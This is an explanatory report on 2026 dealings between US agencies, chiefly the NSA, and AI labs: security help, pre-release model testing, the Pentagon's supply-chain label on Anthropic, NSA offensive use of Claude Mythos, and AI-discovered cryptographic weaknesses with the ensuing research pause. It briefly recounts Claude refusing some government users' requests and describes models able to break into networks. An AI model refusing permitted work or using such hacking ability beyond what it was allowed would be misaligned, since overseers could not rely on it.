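Parts of the advisory are careless. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, among the models copied. Its list for Moonshot includes a model that OpenAI gives away under a licence allowing almost any use. These slips are a reason to want the underlying evidence before accepting the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the "core" of these firms' strategy. They do not disprove the main accusation, which labs had already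 made. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms earlier in the year.

### The NSA's offer to the labs

The NSA has a centre for this work, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which deals with companies. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to the agency's page, the centre offers knowledge of foreign threats, technical expertise and partnerships. Its stated purpose is to secure AI in national security systems and at defence contractors, but it also aims to work with industry more widely.

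On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs to defend them. Lotz quotes the agency as saying that the collaboration "ensures" that American companies' technology stays secure. No agency can ensure that, and the statement gave no examples of attacks the agency had stopped. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) explains that the agency was apparently responding to reports that it had pressed labs to pause research on cryptography. The NSA therefore had a reason to stress its help.

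In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies. According to prosecutors, he copied the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. An FBI investigation led to the charges, and spotting that kind of copying did not require knowledge of foreign codes.

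### What only an agency can supply

The clearest reason to involve a signals intelligence agency is advance warning, since an agency that reads a foreign service's messages may learn of an operation before the target does. The NSA gave IBM such a warning about Soviet eavesdropping, and a lab could need one if a foreign service recruited an employee or tampered with a shipment of chips.

Some threat intelligence comes from outside the agencies. In 2013 Mandiant, a private security firm, published a detailed report on a Chinese military hacking unit. Landau credits the report with making the US government more willing to speak publicly. The labs can also see suspicious requests to their own models. When the White House promised in April 2026 to share information about distillation, a Lawfare commentary welcomed the quick response but called the planned actions underwhelming.

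Labs also need the government's help to vet employees, because companies cannot search police and intelligence files. But the FBI and other agencies can do the vetting without the NSA. Vetting would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place someone in a lab, but it would give officials influence over whom the lab hires and could exclude many honest researchers from abroad.

Testing a lab's defences is mostly work for contractors, who can imitate criminals and many state hackers. Only a few intelligence agencies could convincingly imitate an attacker at RAND's fifth level, and an agency that tried would have a conflict of interest. A realistic test might use a secret flaw in common software. The lab would then want the flaw fixed, and the agency would lose a way into its foreign targets' computers. If the agency left the flaw out of the test, the lab would overestimate its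 security.

The testers would also learn the lab's weaknesses. The theft of EternalBlue shows that the NSA can't always protect such secrets, so a lab should share no more than the test requires.

Landau admires the NSA's defensive work but concludes that it is the wrong agency to lead in protecting private networks. Telecommunications is an international business, and foreign customers were wary of the NSA even before 2013. AI labs also sell their models around the world. She would prefer a body closer to the needs of industry and other countries, and names NIST as the natural choice within the US government, although Dual EC had damaged NIST's reputation.

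A 2002 law required NIST to collect advice on secure computer settings, which agencies had kept in scattered paper files. NIST turned the advice into checklists that computers can run automatically. The NSA helped, but NIST was in charge and anyone could read the result. A similar arrangement could cover most of what AI labs need, including standards for isolated networks and for hardware that protects model weights. It would work less well for warnings based on intercepted messages, because the NSA may be willing to give such warnings only in secret to the lab concerned.

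## US agencies and AI labs: testing, contracts and pressure

US agencies help protect AI labs from foreign spies. They also test AI models before release, buy them for their own work and sometimes decide who else may use them. They can influence a lab through legal orders, contracts or informal requests. A lab must obey a legal order, though it can usually challenge the order in court. It can choose whether to sign a contract, which then binds it. Informal requests have no legal force, but a lab may hesitate to refuse an official whose colleagues issue the orders and award the contracts.

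### The NSA's centre and its former director

General Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 until early 2024, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The agency has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA describes the centre's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This covers how a lab trains a model and how the model behaves, as well as preventing theft. Labs can decline the centre's help.

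OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, about four months after he stepped down as director of the National Security Agency. He also joined the board committee that advises on safety and security. The company said it wanted his experience in cybersecurity. Edward Snowden called the appointment a betrayal of the public.

OpenAI's reason is plausible, because few people know more than Nakasone about how state hackers work. Customers also know that he is on the board, whereas only one member of Crypto AG's board knew about the CIA's role. There is no public evidence that he has steered OpenAI on the NSA's behalf, and his legal duties as a director are to OpenAI. But he knows the officials who might want a favour from the company, and outsiders would struggle to find out if one of them contacted him.

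### Testing before release

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let it test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

Under these agreements, a lab lets government testers use a model before its public release. The testers look for abilities that matter to national security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, but they can't veto a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when models came out. A lab would probably want to delay a launch anyway if it learned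 that the model could hack into banks.

The NSA takes part in this civilian testing. DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that a group called TRAINS does the testing under CAISI's supervision, with members from the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. The group has not disclosed which tests it will use. The arrangement resembles the one for encryption standards, where NIST was in charge and drew on the NSA's expertise.

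After the Dual EC affair, NIST tried to win back trust by publishing more of its work. CAISI may now be publishing less. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish what it could. Budd pointed out that CAISI had warned businesses, through its published tests, about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. If CAISI tests in secret, customers get no such warnings and other researchers can't check its methods.

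### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a formal part in reviewing new models. The review works like this:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the US cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director consults other agencies and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
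3. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The NSA's director decides whether to share the government's assessment with the developer.

The order forbids officials from turning this into a compulsory licence. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because labs could take part without delaying their releases.

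Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that only the third step is voluntary. He wrote that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA applies the label using tests that the developer can't see or contest. TechTarget also doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to the government or hope to.

The order attaches no penalty to the label, so its effect depends largely on how others use it. A government buyer might avoid a covered model whose developer had refused the review. The NSA has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could reveal its own hacking methods and let developers train their models to pass. But secrecy also means developers have to trust the NSA's word, as Dual EC's users did.

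DiMolfetta reports that the White House told developers the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testing before release matters most for these models, because a company can withdraw a faulty model that it runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

### What "access to all the models" means

In the months after the order, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it, according to DiMolfetta. A national security directive issued that June had instructed intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Kosiba didn't name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased model.

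"Access" can mean several different arrangements, which give the lab very different amounts of control.

| Form of access | Who runs the model | What the lab can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company service | The lab or its cloud provider | Monitor requests and close the account | GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's government-approved service |
| Copy inside government | The agency, on its own network | Set contract terms and train the model to refuse some tasks, but see little of its use | Models on the military's classified networks |
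| Testing before release | Usually the lab, for a limited time | Agree on the scope and end the access | CAISI's agreements |

Running a copy of a model on a classified network gives an agency the most independence, because the lab can't read the agency's requests or suddenly cut off its access. But the agency needs its own chips to do this. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones.

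A signals intelligence agency can't easily separate testing a model from using it. An NSA tester who finds that a model can break into a well-defended American network has also learned that it might break into a Chinese one. Kosiba said that staff would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI was legal, but that promise is about surveillance law and doesn't limit what the agency may do with knowledge gained from a test.

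### Anthropic refuses a contract term

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It relaxed some of its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute that followed, drawing on a later court opinion.

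In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Up to that point, the department was using its influence as a customer. It wanted a product without restrictions, Anthropic wouldn't sell it one, and either side could have declined the deal.

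On 3 March Hegseth used the department's legal powers to formally determine that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The decision also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the move was unprecedented and the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries.

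On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks, as Nik Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. OpenAI had added safety clauses to its own deal and the department accepted them, according to Ferreira (2026) in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. So the department was willing to accept some limits, at least when a supplier didn't insist on Anthropic's wording.

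Some critics think all the labs are too close to the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, cites the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as evidence of an intimate relationship. The Intercept had to sue to obtain these contracts, so although purchasing usually leaves written records, the public may have to go to court to read them.

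### The NSA uses Mythos anyway

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models even though it belongs to the Defense Department. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about fifty organisations so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic named only twelve, and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the unnamed ones.

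Later that month the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The programme was meant for defence, but it reached the NSA, which also breaks into computers, before it reached CISA.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, said on 1 May that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a model that refuses an instruction could endanger soldiers during a battle but would mostly waste the tester's time in a security test.

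Later in May, the New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA's classified networks. Patricia Miller (2026) writes in *US Intelligence Agencies Secure Contract with Anthropic AI Amid Controversy* that the contract bars the use of Mythos on data about US citizens. If so, Anthropic kept at least part of the condition that the Defense Department had rejected. But Miller's report appeared on an investment website, which is a weak source for the terms of a classified contract.

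In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, adds that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted and set up the software. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

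A person close to Anthropic defended the work to the Financial Times by saying that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack", and that adversaries would build such tools regardless. Paganini finds this argument reasonable but says it doesn't explain why a model too dangerous for an ordinary security researcher is safe to give to a spy agency without confirmed oversight from Congress. Small Wars Journal raises the concern that governments are securing privileged access to AI before the law catches up.

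The engineers also bring the NSA's dual mission into the lab's own work. Project Glasswing exists to get serious software flaws fixed, and its partners had found more than 10,000 by June. The NSA can keep flaws it finds secret if the other agencies that vote on disclosure agree. An Anthropic engineer working at the NSA could therefore learn of a flaw in software that Glasswing's partners use and be forbidden to tell them.

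### An export order shuts the models down

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to ensure it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Rules meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners similarly left many Americans with weaker encryption in the 1990s.

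The order even affected the NSA. On 19 June some of its analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions under existing arrangements. The interruption to the NSA's work came from a different department using a different law, not from the supply-chain label.

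The NSA had apparently found Mythos valuable. According to Defense One, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that the model took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Even on the official's account, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in important government systems, which improves security if someone then fixes them.

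The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* could cite only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic thought officials might have misunderstood some security flaws in Fable 5. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a process set out in statute, according to Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

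In late June the Commerce Department let approved "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but did not say how it chose them. It later lifted the remaining restrictions that had affected the NSA, ending a legal order that had covered two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks and had promised to develop standards and protocols for future releases, according to GovCon Wire.

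By late summer the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos on the defences of US military networks. It was also testing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to current and former officials who spoke to the New York Times. The rest of the Defense Department was still removing Anthropic's products. The 180 days allowed for this ran out on 2 September. On 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete.

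### Where the lawsuits stand

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

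The second case depends on a 2018 law on the security of government technology. The law lets a department exclude a product if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The department must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress seems to have had hidden tampering in mind, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

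The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) nevertheless found "ample support" for the department's decision. Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. The judges accepted that these facts left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. They rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's support for regulating AI.

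Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, though the majority had held that the department told the company promptly and gave it a fair chance to respond afterwards. CCIA, a trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer be sure what counted as a supply-chain risk.

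The facts in the opinion are a good reason not to buy Claude for combat, since a commander needs to know that software will work, but a weaker reason to treat the company like a saboteur. Many products have safety limits that a customer might want to override, and the ruling could let a department punish any supplier that declined to remove them. The NSA exception also suggests that a less intrusive measure was available, because the government was able to judge the risk of each use separately.

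Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The petition for the full court to hear the case was apparently still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. Unless the court rules otherwise, the Defense Department may bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the department. Other customers can still buy Claude.

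### Reports of models held back

On 6 December Axios reported much less visible pressure. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

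This is one outlet's account, and it names no models, companies or officials. It attributes the rejections to the administration but does not say that the NSA made the decisions. Some of the "several" models may be those that the Commerce Department restricted in June, which was already public knowledge. The report is also somewhat at odds with the executive order's ban on compulsory licensing, although a lab that agrees to hold back a model has not technically been refused a licence.

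The NSA's statement of 8 December about defending the labs also replied to this report. Lotz quotes the agency as saying that it "is not slowing down advances in technology" and that its help lets companies develop their products "at full speed with confidence". The denial is general and leaves open whether officials have held back particular models. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency also did not say whether it had asked labs to pause research on encryption.

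VandeHei approves of the private cooperation, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". There is a case for it, since an official who announces that a model can break a widely used program also tells attackers where to look, and a private telephone call is faster than a lawsuit. His claim that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models properly is probably too strong, since CAISI tests them too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is separate from GCHQ, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

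The labs have reason to go along with an informal request they think is wrong, even if the agency makes no new threat. The Defense Department showed in March that it would punish a refusal, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take two models off the market at once.

A private request also lets an agency avoid explaining whose interests the request serves. A model that finds flaws for defenders will sometimes find ones that the NSA is using against foreign targets, which would give the agency its own reason to want a delay. The agency might tell the lab only that the model was dangerous. Under the statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June, officials might have to put their reasons in writing, and a judge could at least read them in private.

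## Limits on cryptography research, 1977–1981 and 2026

According to several news reports, the NSA privately asked AI labs in 2026 to pause some of their research on breaking encryption. The agency had also tried to restrain university cryptographers in the 1970s, when it worried that they were publishing better ways to protect messages. The worry in 2026 was that AI models were finding new ways to read encrypted messages.

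### The letter of July 1977

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published the Stanford work on public-key cryptography. He complained that it was "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption", a subject covered by the arms export rules. According to Corrigan-Gibbs in *Keeping Secrets*, Meyer listed the journal issues containing Martin Hellman's articles without naming him. He suggested that the institute and its authors could face prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Reporters at Science magazine then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

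To avoid a clash, Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to stay away from, but its staff wouldn't tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could safely publish. Schwartz thought the rules on classified information did not apply to unclassified research. The arms export law was less clear, because on a broad reading, giving a talk about an algorithm could count as exporting a weapon. But a prosecution might fail because the Constitution protects free speech. Schwartz concluded that they could publish, and added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him.

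That October, two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at a conference at Cornell University. Schwartz advised against it, since a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. The students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the conference passed without incident.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Patent law gave the government a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says disclosure would harm national security. Breaking the order is a crime. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. A group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received one covering a cheap voice scrambler. Newspapers reported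 both cases, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew both orders within months. The law did little to restrict academics, because most of them published their ideas without applying for a patent.

Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He was puzzled that young researchers cared about encryption, since he thought the only early buyers outside government were drug dealers. He went to California to ask them, and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had not yet taken up. Inman still worried that foreign governments would adopt their methods and become much harder to overhear.

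An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or ask for voluntary cooperation. He apparently tried first for a law modelled on the one that controls atomic secrets. According to the NSA's own history, the bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted the Pentagon to have less control over trade and research. Hellman also saw a practical problem, because researchers who expected trouble over a paper would give a hundred talks about it before submitting it.

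Inman then appealed to the researchers in public. In the 1979 speech where he denied that the NSA had tampered with DES, he also warned that unrestrained publication could damage both of the agency's missions. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented.

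The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography. It also started too late to contain the most important ideas. After Scientific American described the RSA system in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

The NSA had more lasting influence over research through grants. It already reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation that touched on its work. It cleared one from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was too vague for the agency to "spot the threat". In 1979 another of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman, applied for a grant, and the NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman protested, fearing that the agency would classify his results, and the foundation funded him instead. Funding bodies often don't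 explain why they reject a proposal, so it is hard to tell how much research the NSA prevented in this way.

Inman later said the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he feared because almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption, though export controls may also have limited it. He told Corrigan-Gibbs he would ask, if he had to decide again, how quickly strong encryption could reach the companies that needed it. Hellman would still have published most of his work, but he regrets letting his ego make the decision.

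### Claude's attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes flaws in cryptographic algorithms themselves. The model had already found many bugs in encryption software, where programmers had used a sound algorithm carelessly.

The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in this grid that nobody had noticed. A symmetry helps an attacker infer something about one part of the grid from another, which leaves less to search.

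Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reports that the attack halved HAWK's key strength, and that finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Halving a 128-bit key to 64 bits, for example, makes the search about 18 billion billion times shorter. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) adds that a 96-core server recovered a key for HAWK-256, a challenge version, in three hours and 42 minutes.

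The second attack targeted a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it still needed an impractical number of chosen messages and did not threaten the full cipher.

Anthropic could publish these results safely because no working product depended on HAWK or on seven-round AES. Publication let other people check the results and act on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed the work the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process the same day, according to PostQuantum.com. Cryptographers want attacks to appear at this stage, before banks or browsers use the method.

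### Findings that the labs kept secret

The next discoveries concerned encryption already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't fix them as they would fix a bug, and users have to switch to a different method.

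The companies had told the government about the findings, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to them. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Much of the rest of the story comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs and officials begin private talks | Unnamed sources |
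| October | Anthropic puts cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Unnamed sources |
| 2 December | NSA calls for a faster change of encryption | Public statement |
| 3 December | New York Times reports that the NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm their findings | Public statement |
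| 6 December | Reuters reports proposed rules for research | Unnamed sources |
| 8 December | NSA denies slowing technology; Anthropic limits Claude's use | Public statements |

Accounts of the pause differ slightly. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says that the NSA made the request and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times as saying that the request came "in recent weeks", but one of Reuters' sources dates Anthropic's pause to October. The agency may have approached the labs at different times.

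It is also unclear how much work stopped. By Faisal's account, the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, which would narrow the work rather than end it. Anthropic published new research on the mathematics of lattices on 30 November, when its cryptography work had supposedly been on hold for weeks. It may have finished that research earlier, or the pause may have covered only some topics. OpenAI's motives are uncertain too. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from codebreaking mathematics, and that the New York Times reported the NSA's request only later.

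Neither the labs' joint statement nor the NSA's reply of 8 December settles this. The labs did not mention a pause. In the statement Lotz quotes, the NSA denied slowing down technology but did not mention a pause either. An agency could ask three companies to stop one line of research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

### The warning of 2 December

The NSA addressed its warning to the operators and suppliers of national security systems, the government computers that hold classified information. It told them to list the public-key methods they used, identify equipment they could not update, and move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not name the companies or the algorithms.

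The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The government had already moved its deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems had to meet the post-quantum requirement from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the warning.

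Many readers connected the warning with lattice research that Anthropic had published two days earlier on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA. A newly formed group of independent cryptographers found that the attack in that research would take far more computing than existing attacks, which were already impractical. The labs later confirmed that the warning referred to their unpublished findings, which are unrelated to lattices and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

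Anthropic nevertheless said that the lattice work had left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the new standards over the long run. The government was therefore hurrying people from methods with a secret weakness to methods that one leading lab trusted slightly less than before. This supports Daniel Bernstein's argument for using an old and a new method together, although the old layer adds less protection if it is a method the labs have weakened.

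### Which algorithms are affected

No official or lab had named an affected algorithm by 8 December. NIST said on 3 December that it was reassessing its "quantum-vulnerable" standards and would soon publish an earlier date for retiring them. That term covers RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, so it does little to identify any affected algorithm.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects hints from other people. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who reproduced Claude's work on the curves' seeds, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable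 that P-256, the most widely used NIST curve, was broken. According to Faisal's article, 2,048-bit RSA was not broken.

These hints mostly point to elliptic curves, but some of the people giving them may have been repeating one another. If the hints are right, the innocent origin of the P-256 seed would not protect the curve, since a new attack could work on every curve of that size.

Even a true report that P-256 is "broken" would not mean that anyone can read P-256 traffic. Schneier explains in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result can be major news to cryptographers and still be useless against real messages. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. VandeHei's account of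 the findings is a little more alarming, since he writes that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Soghoian thinks the silence itself did harm. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the warning. He fears that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and accidentally take important systems offline. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. He wants them to be free to explain the problem, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, but outsiders lacked the technical details to judge that either.

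### The proposed rules

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown AI companies proposed rules. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would also get a "first look" at any significant result in codebreaking.

Reuters could not find out whether these would become legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do secret work for it, but it has rarely used them to control theoretical science. The labs also employ many foreign experts, who generally can't get American clearances. One source said some might lose the right to see their own work.

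If the NSA saw the results first, it would also have to choose between using a weakness and revealing it, as it does with software flaws. Other departments vote on disclosing those flaws, but nobody has said whether they would vote on these results. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the labs found them. There is no public evidence that it did, and the agency would have reason to keep quiet either way.

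### The case for restraint

Publishing an attack on encryption that is in use helps attackers immediately, while defenders may need years to respond. Some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life. Switching to a new method also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and the hospital needs three years to change its encryption. The last records it sends by the old method will be sensitive until thirteen years from now. An attack that becomes practical before then will expose some of the records, so each month it is delayed protects some patients.

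VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make its own progress. RAND doubted that labs could keep out the most capable states, but those states couldn't steal a method that nobody had developed. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that two days later Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, went further and suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. Smith also wanted advanced models to undergo compulsory government testing and cloud companies to check their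 customers' identities.

### The case against

The main objection to limiting research is that other people will make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

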